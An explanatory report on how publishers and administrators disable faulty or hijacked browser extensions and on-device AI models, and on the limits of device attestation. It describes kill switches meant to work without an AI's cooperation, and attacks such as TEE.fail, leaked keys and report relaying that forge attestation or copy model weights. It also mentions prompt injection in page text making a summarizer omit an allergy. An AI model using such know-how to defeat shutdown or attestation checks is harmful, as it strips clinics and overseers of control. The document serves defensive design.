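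Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process* reserves its stricter block, which Firefox users can't override, for add-ons that seem to break policy on purpose, have critical security flaws, compromise privacy or seriously evade users' consent. Mozilla's requirements for a less severe "soft block" let users re-enable the add-on but prevent new installations. If automatic updates are on, Firefox replaces the blocked version with an approved one when it becomes available.

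Mozilla can block a range of an extension's versions in Firefox, according to its *AMO Blocklist*. In a case like the Cyberhaven compromise, it could therefore block the hijacked version and leave the clean ones running. Chrome sends Google only the extension's ID, so Google's blocks appear to cover every version.

### Administrators, servers and expiring keys

An administrator can disable an extension without waiting for Google or Mozilla. Chromium has a function that unloads installed extensions that policy doesn't allow. In an emergency, the clinic group's administrator would remove the summarizer from the forced-installation list.

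Waiting for a corrected version could take longer. Google says Chrome won't install an update while one of the extension's own pages, including a side panel, is open. If a nurse keeps the summarizer's side panel open throughout a shift, the old version may run all day.

The publisher can also switch off the server that writes the summaries. This stops the summaries immediately on every laptop, but the extension can still read pages, and a hijacked version could still send records to an attacker's server. The clinic group could block the attacker's address on its own network, but that might not protect a laptop at a nurse's home.

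The scanners need a different method because their model is on the device. The manufacturer can send them a new signed list of approved hashes that omits the faulty model. A scanner that has already loaded the model must also unload it, or the new list will have no effect until the next restart. Deleting the file would save space, but keeping it makes it easier to restore the model if it was disabled by mistake.

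An expiring licence lets the manufacturer disable a model without sending a stop command. Suppose the scanner needs a key to decrypt its model, and each key works for eight days. The server normally issues a new key each time the scanner connects. To disable the model, the manufacturer stops issuing keys and waits for the last one to expire. For this to work, the scanner must have a clock that its user can't set back, and it must delete the decrypted model from memory when the key expires.

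### Extensions that outlived their store listings

Palant (2023) found 34 malicious extensions and reported in June that Google had removed 26 of them. Installed copies stayed in users' browsers, and as far as Palant could tell, Google had not yet added the extensions to its blocklist. A reader then reported a warning from Chrome, so Google may have acted on at least some of them within days.

Later that year, Chrome 117 began telling users when an installed extension had left the store because its developer had withdrawn it, it had broken store policy or Google had marked it as malware, according to Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*. Users can then remove the extension or hide the warning. Chrome already disabled known malware automatically, but it gave no notice of other removals before version 117, according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome will soon start removing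 extensions that may be unsafe* (2023).

In 2026, Google removed QuickLens, an extension for searching by image, from its store and automatically disabled installed copies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developer put QuickLens up for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it, and that the store listing showed a new owner from 1 February 2026. On 17 February, the new owner sent a malicious update to about 7,000 users, according to SC Media's *Chrome extension ‘QuickLens’ removed after stealing crypto and spreading malware* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* reports that the update tried to steal passwords, the contents of Gmail inboxes and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Disabling the extension stopped further theft through it, but attackers who already had a user's recovery phrase could still empty the wallet.

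Users may also have to act themselves. When Google and Microsoft removed the extension ModHeader from their stores in July 2026, ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) advised people to uninstall it immediately. It also advised them to check their account's sync settings, which could reinstall the extension, and to consider replacing any login credentials they had used with it.

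Removal from one store often doesn't carry over to another. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (2026) found 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that stayed in Microsoft's Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google had removed them from its Chrome store for malware.

A removed extension can also return to the same store. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* (2026) reports that one of the two AITOPIA impostors that copied people's AI conversations was back in Chrome's store by August 2026. Its operators released a clean version in July. About two weeks later, they added 21 lines of code that opened an advertising link whenever the extension updated. The new code was much less harmful than the old, but it reached company computers through Google's update servers.

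### How long the clinic group would have to wait

Assume the clinic group or its supplier takes 24 hours to detect a problem and two hours to decide what to do. The laptops check for new instructions every five hours, and each scanner connects once a week. In the worst case, a device checks in just before the group issues the command and doesn't receive it until its next contact.

| Stage | Laptops | Scanners |
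|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Deciding | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Waiting for contact, at worst | 5 hours | 168 hours |
| Total, at worst | 31 hours | 194 hours |
| Total, on average | 28.5 hours | 110 hours |

The averages assume the decision comes at a random point between two contacts. Twenty-four hours is a reasonable figure for a well-run company, since Cyberhaven's staff took about 22 hours to notice the malicious update. But when a problem goes unnoticed for as long as Urban VPN Proxy's did, the last five hours make little difference.

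For the laptops, faster detection would save the most time. Halving the detection time would cut the worst case from 31 hours to 19, while checking for instructions twice as often would cut it only to 28.5. The scanners would gain more from connecting every day, which would cut their worst case from 194 hours to 50.

If each of the 60 scanners makes eight scans a day, they would make about 2,200 scans with the faulty model during the average delay of 110 hours. With daily contact, they would make about 760. A laptop that is switched off also misses the command, but the delay does no harm because the extension isn't running, whereas an offline scanner may be examining patients the whole time.

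The group could reach most nurses much faster by telephone. If the scanner has a button that hides the model's marks, a nurse can press it as soon as the call comes, even in a house without a signal.

### Whether a device should stop when it loses contact

If a device loses its connection and keeps running, it may continue to use a faulty model, but shutting it down may leave patients without a working device. The safer choice depends on how likely a fault is and what still works after the model stops.

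In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 home scans show something that needs attention, and a clinician working alone would find 16 of them. A sound model's marks raise this to 18, while a faulty model's marks lower it to 14 because the clinician pays less attention to unmarked areas. Turning off the marks therefore loses two findings if the model is sound and gains two if it is faulty. With these numbers, it is worth turning them off only if the model is more likely faulty than sound.

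Nurses often work in places with poor reception, so a few days without a connection is little evidence of a fault. The scanner should keep showing the marks during a normal gap in connection and turn them off when it receives a confirmed warning. It should almost never lock completely, because a clinician without an image would find none of the 20 during the visit.

If a scanner had a three-day licence and made contact weekly, its model would be off for four days out of every seven even when nothing was wrong. An eight-day licence wouldn't interrupt normal use, but a scanner that missed its weekly contact could run the faulty model for up to 218 hours after the fault appeared, including 26 hours for detection and decision. This is longer than the ordinary worst case of 194 hours, but without an expiring licence, a scanner that never reconnected could use the faulty model indefinitely.

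The same scanner can have different rules for different functions. After three days without contact, it could lock old patient records, which a thief might want, and still let a nurse take new images. The laptops can have stricter rules, because staff can read the full record when the summarizer stops.

### What a command can't reach

A thief can keep a stolen scanner offline so that a command to erase it never arrives. An expiring key helps because it doesn't depend on receiving a command. But someone with root access may be able to copy the decrypted model before the key expires, or change the software to ignore the expiry date.

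Malicious software on a laptop can also block the address that commands come from. Chrome users can turn off the Safe Browsing check, according to Chromium's description of it.

Models with open weights are the hardest to withdraw. If an extension runs a copy of Gemma on the user's computer, Google can remove the model from a website but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The extension's publisher could stop only its own extension from loading the model.

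### The Firefox certificate failure

A mechanism that can stop every copy of a program can also do so by accident. On 4 May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla had used to sign nearly all of Firefox's more than 15,000 add-ons expired. Firefox could no longer verify the add-ons, so it disabled them even though nothing was wrong with their code. Mooney (2019), in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, estimates that 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

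Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, write that Mozilla had already generated a replacement for the expiring certificate and planned to deploy it. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) explains that the team responsible knew the old certificate was about to expire but believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. Mozilla's tests didn't check how the browser would behave on a future date.

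Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* describes how Mozilla fixed the outage. Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so Mozilla first sent out a change that suppressed further checks, to protect people whose add-ons still worked. An engineer then drove to the secure site that held the root key, to make a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Firefox would accept it as a substitute, so Mozilla didn't have to sign every add-on again.

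Mozilla delivered the certificate inside a special add-on, through a system it normally used for research studies. It began sending the fix less than nine hours after the team started work, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. The fix didn't reach Firefox on Android or people who had opted out of studies, among others. Some users had to turn on data collection to get it, and Mozilla later deleted the data it hadn't wanted to collect. Some users also lost data their add-ons had stored. Mozilla released eight versions of the add-on and six new versions of Firefox.

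An expiring licence on the clinic group's scanners could fail in the same way. If the manufacturer's licence server broke down for more than eight days, every scanner would lose its model, and a common expiry date would make them all stop at once. Different expiry dates would give the manufacturer time to notice the first failures. A test scanner with its clock set a month ahead could reveal the problem before any of the clinics' scanners stopped.

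### Deliberate misuse and pressure

Browser makers also disable software for reasons unrelated to security. In August 2026, Google removed the screenshot extension GoFullPage, which had more than 11 million users, from its store. Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026) reports that browsers disabled it for some users and warned them that it might be unsafe. Its developer said the cause was a copyright complaint, and there was no evidence of malware. Chromium's greylist makes such mistakes less harmful because users can turn the extension back on.

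The reason for a block isn't always public. When Chrome disabled the extension Save as Image Type as malware in March 2026, users suspected that it had been redirecting shopping commissions. Android Authority asked Google for an explanation but hadn't received one when it published *This popular Chrome extension just got flagged for malware* (2026). The block may well have been justified, but without an official account of what the extension had done, users couldn't tell what they needed to do after the block.

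Google has also used this power to enforce its own technical rules. *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2014) announced that Chrome on Windows could disable extensions that weren't hosted in Google's store. According to Android Authority (2026), Google permanently disabled extensions in the older Manifest V2 format in July 2025, and in June 2026 it removed a setting that let users get around this. *Google removes all MV2 extensions from web store* (2026), a post on Brave's community forum, says the last of these extensions, including the ad blocker uBlock Origin, left the store on 1 September. People can keep them only by staying on Chrome 138 or earlier, which is outdated.

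Google had security reasons for both changes and announced them in advance. Still, the changes show that a company that controls a browser can disable non-malicious software on its users' computers and eventually remove the users' ability to refuse.

An attacker with access to a control system could do much worse. In February 2022, attackers broke into the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service and sent commands that knocked tens of thousands of modems offline. The modems accepted commands from that network, so the attackers didn't need to break into each one. An intruder in the scanner manufacturer's control system, or an angry employee with the right login, could likewise disable scanners at every clinic that bought them.

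The manufacturer could also threaten to disable the scanners in a dispute over prices, and a government could order it to disable a foreign hospital's scanners. Encryption and signatures would not protect against either, because the command would come from the company that holds the key. Clinics can protect themselves only by limiting what the manufacturer's command can do without their agreement.

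### A disable procedure for the scanners

The clinic group and the manufacturer could agree on these rules:

- The scanner accepts only signed commands that name the model's hash, the devices concerned and the action. Each command also has a number, so that nobody can record an old one and send it again. The key for these commands is different from the key that signs models.
- To turn off the model on more than five scanners, the command needs two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the clinic group. Either can act alone on up to five.
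- The command goes to three scanners first. If they still take images after an hour, it goes to the rest.
- The group keeps its own log of every command, in a place the manufacturer can't edit.
- The manufacturer gives a written reason, and the group can reach someone at any hour who has the power to reverse a mistake. Unpaid bills are never a reason to disable a model in use.
- The scanner continues to take and display images without the model, and has a local button that hides the marks.

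Requiring two signatures prevents one dishonest employee from disabling every scanner, but it can also delay the response to an emergency. The group would need a second person on call, or the two-hour decision in the calculation could take all night. Staging adds much less delay, since waiting an hour after disabling the first three scanners raises the worst case from 194 hours to 195.

The timing of an appeal also has to depend on the urgency. Mozilla gives developers three days to respond if it thinks they can fix a problem, but it usually blocks an add-on without contacting them when the violation is severe or seems intentional. The clinic group could similarly disable first and hear objections afterwards when patients may be in danger.

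The log can prove which commands the group sent, but not whether a scanner carried them out. Someone who has taken over a scanner can make it report that the model is off while the model is still running.

### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on edge AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, calls for "accessible kill switches, override controls or independent shutdown mechanisms" on every edge AI system that acts autonomously or affects safety. Under the guidance, these controls must work without the AI's cooperation, and organizations should test them regularly. Where AI controls physical equipment, the guidance also calls for a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring closes automatically.

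The first of the guidance's three parts is about attackers. It recommends that organizations monitor how devices behave and isolate those that act strangely. If a device is often offline, some of this protection has to work locally. Small organizations can start with simple rules, such as automatically quarantining a device that makes an unexpected connection. Organizations should also plan how to isolate and recover a compromised AI system.

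The second part covers the systems themselves. Organizations should list every device that uses AI, rank each by the harm its failure could cause, and record whether a manual alternative exists. They should keep an inventory of models, software and datasets so that they can quickly "patch, replace, disable or quarantine" a faulty component. They should run only approved and signed models, and give AI systems their own login credentials and only the access they need. For lost or stolen devices, the Centre recommends rapid remote wiping and immediate withdrawal of access. For retired devices, it recommends destroying the encryption keys so that nobody can read the stored data.

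Under the third part, which covers people and their work, organizations should find out where devices send personal data, decide which actions need human approval, and train operators to recognize unreliable output and take over. Logs of the AI's actions and of human interventions should resist tampering.

The Centre suggests applying the guidance to one device first, by asking what it decides, what influences those decisions, what happens if it fails, and what people can use instead. In the clinic group's scanner, the model decides which areas to mark, and its decisions depend on the image and the software that prepares it. If the model fails, a clinician may overlook something. Clinicians can examine the image without marks instead, but this fallback is reassuring only if they still practise reading unmarked images.

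This is advice on a practical baseline and carries no legal penalties. It sets no deadline for disabling a faulty model and doesn't require two people to approve a shutdown. It recommends local protections and fallbacks but doesn't say how long a device should keep running without contact. The clinic group could follow all of it and still have a worst case of 194 hours.

### European duties on stopping, updating and recall

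The EU's AI Act is binding and treats many medical AI systems as high-risk. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, which resembles delisting. Recall can mean returning the system, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider could therefore recall a system by disabling it remotely, but the Act doesn't require that method.

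As first adopted, the Act applied these duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under this proposal, the scanner's manufacturer would have until August 2028 to comply.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most commercial software and connected devices, probably including the clinic group's summarizing extension. It requires manufacturers to fix security flaws and, where appropriate, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall products that don't meet the rules. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning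 within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts devices covered by the EU's medical device rules, so it would generally not apply to the scanners. Those rules impose their own duties on correction and recall.

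## Device attestation and its weaknesses

When the clinic group orders a scanner to switch off a faulty model, the only confirmation comes from the scanner's own software, which an attacker may control. Device attestation provides better evidence because a protected part of the hardware signs a report on the software the device loaded at startup. A remote party checks this report before trusting the device with data or a model.

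Attestation lets someone elsewhere compare a device's startup software with the versions they expect. It doesn't search for malware or block anything on the device. A login identifies the person but doesn't check the device, so a nurse can log in correctly on a laptop full of malware. Secure boot checks the signatures on a device's startup software and refuses to run anything unapproved, but it doesn't report the result to anyone elsewhere. Antivirus software looks for suspicious programs while the device is running, but it depends on the operating system, so someone with root access can turn it off or feed it false information.

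*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the usual division of work. The device produces evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party, such as a hospital's record system, acts on the result. One server can be both verifier and relying party.

### From challenge to decision

1. The verifier sends the device a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
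2. The device looks up its measurements, which are hashes of its startup software. Code in read-only memory hashed the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashed the core of the operating system before starting that.
3. The protected hardware signs the challenge and the measurements together with its attestation key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to a root key that it already trusts.
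5. It checks that nobody has revoked a certificate in the chain.
6. It compares the measurements with the expected values, and the relying party decides what to allow.

Each boot stage hashes the next one before running it, so a malicious operating system can't stop the bootloader from recording its hash. It also can't erase the hash afterwards, because the hardware keeps the hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite, and that only a restart clears.

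Suppose a toy register starts at 0. To add a measurement, the hardware doubles the current value, adds the measurement, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. A bootloader with hash 5 changes the register to 5, and an operating system with hash 9 changes it to 19. If the challenge was 17, the hardware signs the pair 17 and 19. An altered operating system with hash 10 would leave the register at 20. It could conceal the change by adding a false measurement of 12, because 2 × 20 + 12 = 52, which leaves a remainder of 19. Real registers use hash functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows how to find a false measurement that would produce the expected value.

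Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* recommends running the verifier on a separate server, because a compromised phone could approve itself. The verifier should trust only the attestation data nearest the root, since an attacker can add more certificates to the end of a genuine chain. It should also check which root the chain leads to, because some old phones sign their reports with a key from Android's public source code, which anyone can copy.

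### What organizations release after a check

Birkholz and colleagues describe using attestation to protect a model from the people who buy the device it runs on. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device's protected environment passes attestation.

Attestation can also control access to an organization's data. The browser allowlist doesn't cover a nurse's personal laptop, but if the clinic group's record system required attestation from a registered laptop, the nurse couldn't get records on the personal one, even with the correct password.

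A user's device can also check a server. WhatsApp's AI features process private messages on servers that are meant to keep the text secret even from Meta, WhatsApp's owner. The phone checks the server's attestation report before sending anything. The publisher of the clinic group's summarizer could offer the same check, which would give the group some evidence of what software handles its records. The group can't get that evidence by monitoring the traffic that leaves a laptop.

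In all these cases, the relying party assumes that the report is genuine, that it comes from the machine that will receive the data, and that it still describes that machine. It also assumes that the report covers the software that matters and that this software behaves well.

### Leaked manufacturer keys

Anyone who copies an attestation key can sign false reports that look genuine. On older Android phones, manufacturers installed these keys at the factory, often from a file called a keybox. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that manufacturers deliberately put the same key on many phones, because services could use a key unique to one phone to track its owner.

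Manufacturers normally encrypt the key file, or keybox, so that only the intended device can use it. But their testing tools can also accept unencrypted keyboxes, and some unencrypted keyboxes have leaked. Google forbids them on phones for sale but has no practical way to fully automate the check.

Google publishes a list of revoked keys and usually adds a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may take longer if the leak affects many phones or if Google can first give them new keys. If 50,000 phones share a leaked key, revoking it makes them all fail the check, though almost all of their owners have done nothing wrong. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold on the black market often last between a few days and two weeks, and it advises readers to doubt sellers who claim their keys work for months. However, Google has little evidence of a leak if a thief uses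 the key rarely and never sells it.

A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys mostly help people who have modified their own phones and want a banking app to keep working. Criminals who spread malicious apps widely would need a steady supply of fresh keys, and phishing is cheaper. This argument is convincing for bank fraud but less so for edge models, because a thief needs only one false attestation report to get a model's decryption key. Revoking the attestation key a week later doesn't undo the theft.

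Google is replacing factory-installed attestation keys with remote key provisioning. The factory records only a public key for each device. The device later uses the matching private key to identify itself over the internet and receives short-lived certificates for its attestation keys. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Remote provisioning lets Google revoke one device without affecting others. According to Android Developers, key leaks affect only the older method. A flaw in the secure hardware could presumably still expose a key, but the thief would have only one phone's key and a certificate that soon expires.

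The change also required a new root certificate, which Google began using in February 2026. Since 10 April, phones with remotely provisioned keys have used only the new root. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* warns that any verification system without the new root now rejects most modern Android devices. Verifiers must also keep the old root, because older phones will keep using it indefinitely. Leaked factory keys will therefore remain a problem as long as services accept those phones.

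### TEE.fail and other attacks on server hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that an attacker can also extract attestation keys from a working server. The researchers placed a circuit board between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the data passing between the processor and the memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

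The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. A program might use each part of a secret key to look up one of four table entries. An observer who knows which encrypted value belongs to which entry can then follow the lookups and work out the key without decrypting anything.

The researchers used this method to recover an Intel key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. They used the key to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign reports for programs running without any protection. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that the processor shields from the server's operator.

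The attack also affected Nvidia's AI chips, which produce their own attestation reports. The researchers presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's attestation while running a chatbot interface without protection. A company that sent its model to such a server could receive convincing reports while the server's operator copied the weights.

An attacker needs both control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the method outside research.

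WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before, worked on servers with an older type of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with equipment that also cost under $1,000. They used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and receive a secret that its members share. Intel (2025) describes how Battering RAM made different memory addresses point to the same location, which let the attacker read and change protected data.

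TEE.fail also included an automated service that produced fake attestation reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key and told verifiers to use a revocation list fetched after 9 November, 12 days after the research became public. A verifier that used an older saved list would still accept the fake reports.

Equipment has since become cheaper. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device from $159 of parts that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and can't detect that it is out of date. On Intel servers, the team used this to put a legitimate virtual machine's measurement in a malicious one's attestation report.

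Some attacks don't require anyone to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported another way to make a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. In this attack, called Mior, the attacker must control both the server's startup firmware and the software that runs its virtual machines, and the server must have a device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested one AMD processor. As of November 2026, AMD planned to send server makers a fix in December.

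### The makers' reply

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are "out of scope". Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this technology is supposed to protect against physical access. The makers can answer that their technical papers excluded such attacks years earlier. Excluding them is also reasonable for a customer who trusts a data centre's guards and mainly fears remote attackers or other customers on the same server. But many customers buy protected servers so that they don't have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician, someone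 in the supply chain or a government with a court order could get the brief access that their attack needs.

The reply is even weaker when the adversary has the device. A rival company that wants the clinic scanners' image model can buy a scanner and keep it on a workbench for as long as it likes. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but a scanner has no physical protection from a rival that owns it.

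These attacks were on server processors with removable memory modules, so they don't show that a phone or scanner can be attacked the same way. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary laptops and phones needn't worry about their devices. But that offers device makers little reassurance, because some trusted execution environments in small devices don't encrypt memory at all.

Attestation is much stronger when the person holding the device is honest. If malware infects a nurse's laptop, the attacker is remote and can't physically reach the memory modules. To make the laptop pass attestation, the attacker must break its hardware protections using only software or obtain a key that the verifier still accepts.

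### Genuine reports from another machine

An impostor can sometimes pass an attestation check without forging anything. It forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine, receives a valid report and returns it as its own. The report is new and correctly signed, but it describes a different machine from the one the verifier is communicating with.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of WhatsApp's AI servers before the service launched. At the time, the servers' attestation reports contained no fresh value from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into one server could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from the phone into every report.

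That stopped the reuse of old reports but not the forwarding of new ones. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, including Meta's, and none prevented forwarding, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Some of the attacks also require the genuine server's private key. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is set up, because until then nobody has confirmed the identity of the server the report is tied to. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also proposes tying the report to the current connection.

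With an edge model, an attacker could use a modified phone that gets its attestation responses from an unmodified one. To prevent this, the attestation report can include a public key whose matching private key can't leave the attested phone's hardware. The manufacturer's server then uses that public key to encrypt the model's decryption key, so the modified phone can forward every message but can't recover the decryption key.

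A valid report also doesn't reveal where a machine is. Flashbots gives the example of an operator who runs a server in an uncontrolled basement instead of a guarded data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that organizations issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor they own. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the report matches a certificate. This check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. If a machine is lost, the organization can revoke its certificate without waiting for the processor's maker. The check defeats an outsider who uses a machine at home, but it doesn't help if the organization fails to guard its own machines.

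### What can change after startup

The challenge proves that the signature is new, but the measurements may be hours old. If a laptop starts normally at eight and malicious software gains root access at noon, the register still contains the values from eight. Asking for a new report every five minutes wouldn't reveal the intrusion. A restart would reveal it only if the attacker had changed a file that the device measures at startup.

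De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated a change of this kind on a server. They switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode while it was running, read its memory and restored the original setting. The virtual machine's attestation status stayed the same throughout.

Some services check more than the startup software but still leave a gap between the check and the action it is meant to protect. Google's Play Integrity service gives Android apps a signed verdict on the app, the device and the user's account. Its "classic" mode makes a new assessment for each request, which shortens the gap but takes longer. Its "standard" mode is faster because it stores some results on the phone.

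The clinic group's record system could end each session after an hour. A laptop that stopped meeting the requirements just after a check could then read records for at most an hour, instead of a whole shift, as long as the next check can detect the change.

### Software that the report leaves out

Phones and laptops usually attest to their firmware and operating system, and sometimes to an app. Many of the attacks described earlier don't alter any of these.

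| What happens | Would the usual report change? |
|---|---|
| Someone installs a modified operating system | Yes |
| The browser installs a hijacked extension update | No, because the extension isn't part of the startup software |
| Someone swaps model weights that an app downloaded | No, because the app package is the same |
| Malicious software gains root access after startup | Usually not before a restart |
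| A web page contains a prompt injection | No, because the page is only input |

A laptop with the hijacked version of Cyberhaven's extension could therefore have passed attestation on Christmas Day 2024. Android's hardware report can identify the app that requested it, including the app's version and signing key, but it doesn't cover model weights the app downloads later.

The WhatsApp audit found similar gaps on servers. The system read configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurements, so a dishonest Meta employee could have used those files to load malicious code without changing the attestation report. The measurements also left out tables that describe the server's hardware, which an attacker could have used to access protected memory. Trail of Bits concludes that software should treat any data outside the measurements as potentially hostile.

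Some details in an attestation report may also be unverified values supplied by the device itself. WhatsApp's system trusted the security patch level reported by the server's firmware, so old, compromised firmware could have reported a current patch level. Meta now checks the patch level in AMD's signed certificate instead. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

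### Including the model's hash

The obvious way to detect an altered model is to measure the model too. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which the operating system measures an application before starting it, just as the bootloader measured the operating system. A designer can extend this chain by having the inference engine read the model into memory, hash that copy and add the hash to the register before using the model. The hardware then signs a report that covers everything from the bootloader to the weights.

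A simpler design puts the expected model hash inside the engine, which loads only a model that matches it. The engine's measurement then shows which model it accepts. This needs no change to the attestation hardware, but every new model requires a new version of the engine.

Both designs depend on the software that does the hashing. An attacker who takes over the operating system after startup can report the approved model's hash while running a different model. A trusted execution environment offers better protection, if the model fits inside it. Neither design would detect changes to the weights in memory after the engine had loaded them. As with signed file lists, the hash also has to cover the settings and the code that prepares the input.

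The verifier also needs an up-to-date list of correct values. If a manufacturer supports three versions of the operating system, two engines and four models, a register that combines everything into one value has 24 acceptable values. Reporting the parts separately cuts the list to nine, but the verifier then has to check that the parts belong together. A model that retrains itself on the device would fail this check, as it would other hash checks.

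For AI browser extensions, the browser could add each extension's ID, version and file hashes to the attestation report. These would have distinguished the hijacked version of Cyberhaven's extension from the clean ones, as long as the browser reported them accurately. The report wouldn't cover a model on the publisher's server, which would need its own report.

### Approved software that behaves badly

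Even a complete and truthful attestation report only identifies the software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, says that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". Every scanner that runs the manufacturer's official model passes attestation, even if that model overlooks one type of lesion. A summarizer that leaves out an allergy because of text in a referral letter also passes.

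Attestation also depends on someone choosing good expected values. If the clinic group approves a summarizer update without testing it and adds the new hash to the list, the check will confirm that every laptop runs the untested version.

### How many apps use it

In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for code from Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. They downloaded the apps in April 2025, three months after Google shut down SafetyNet. About 90% of the apps had code from neither.

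| Type of app | Apps | Neither service | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (over a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 2.5% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 1.2% |

Most of the banking and government apps that used either service still relied only on SafetyNet, which no longer worked. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either didn't use SafetyNet to protect anything important or let users through when the check failed.

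Even when an app uses Play Integrity, its developer often didn't choose to. Of the 6,281 apps with code that calls the service, only 142 called it only from their own code, while 1,721 called it only through other developers' packages, such as Google's login tools. The checks in these packages often protect the package maker's servers more than the app.

The figures probably understate how many sensitive apps use attestation. The study counted an app as a banking app if its technical name contained "bank", so it missed banking apps without that word in the name. It also didn't count apps that use Android's hardware attestation directly or a phone maker's own service. But it searched the apps' code for text and didn't observe them running, so some of the apps it counted may never perform a check.

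Google has said that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorized use, but this figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from attestation. In the study, 94.2% of the apps that called Play Integrity also had other protections, such as checks for root access. Banking apps that called it were also much more likely to have such protections than those that didn't (86.0% checked for root access, compared with 51.6%). Developers who adopt attestation seem to take more care with security in general.

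### Secure systems that fail the check

GrapheneOS is an alternative operating system for Google's Pixel phones, based on Android and designed for better security and privacy. Apps that use Play Integrity to require a Google-certified system won't run on it. The GrapheneOS project argues that it is excluded because it doesn't license Google's apps, not for security reasons. The project also says that Play Integrity passes some certified phones whose hardware attestation is broken.

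GrapheneOS's developers propose that apps use Android's hardware attestation directly. The hardware's report contains a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system, so an app's server can accept Google's systems and any others on its own list. GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of its fingerprints for this purpose.

GrapheneOS has an interest in the outcome, but its technical argument is strong. Certification by Google shows that a phone maker met Google's requirements, and an uncertified system can still be secure. A bank can block modified phones without excluding GrapheneOS, but it has to decide which systems to put on its allowlist and add new fingerprints as new phones come out. For a large bank, that seems like little extra work to avoid locking out customers who are unusually careful about security.

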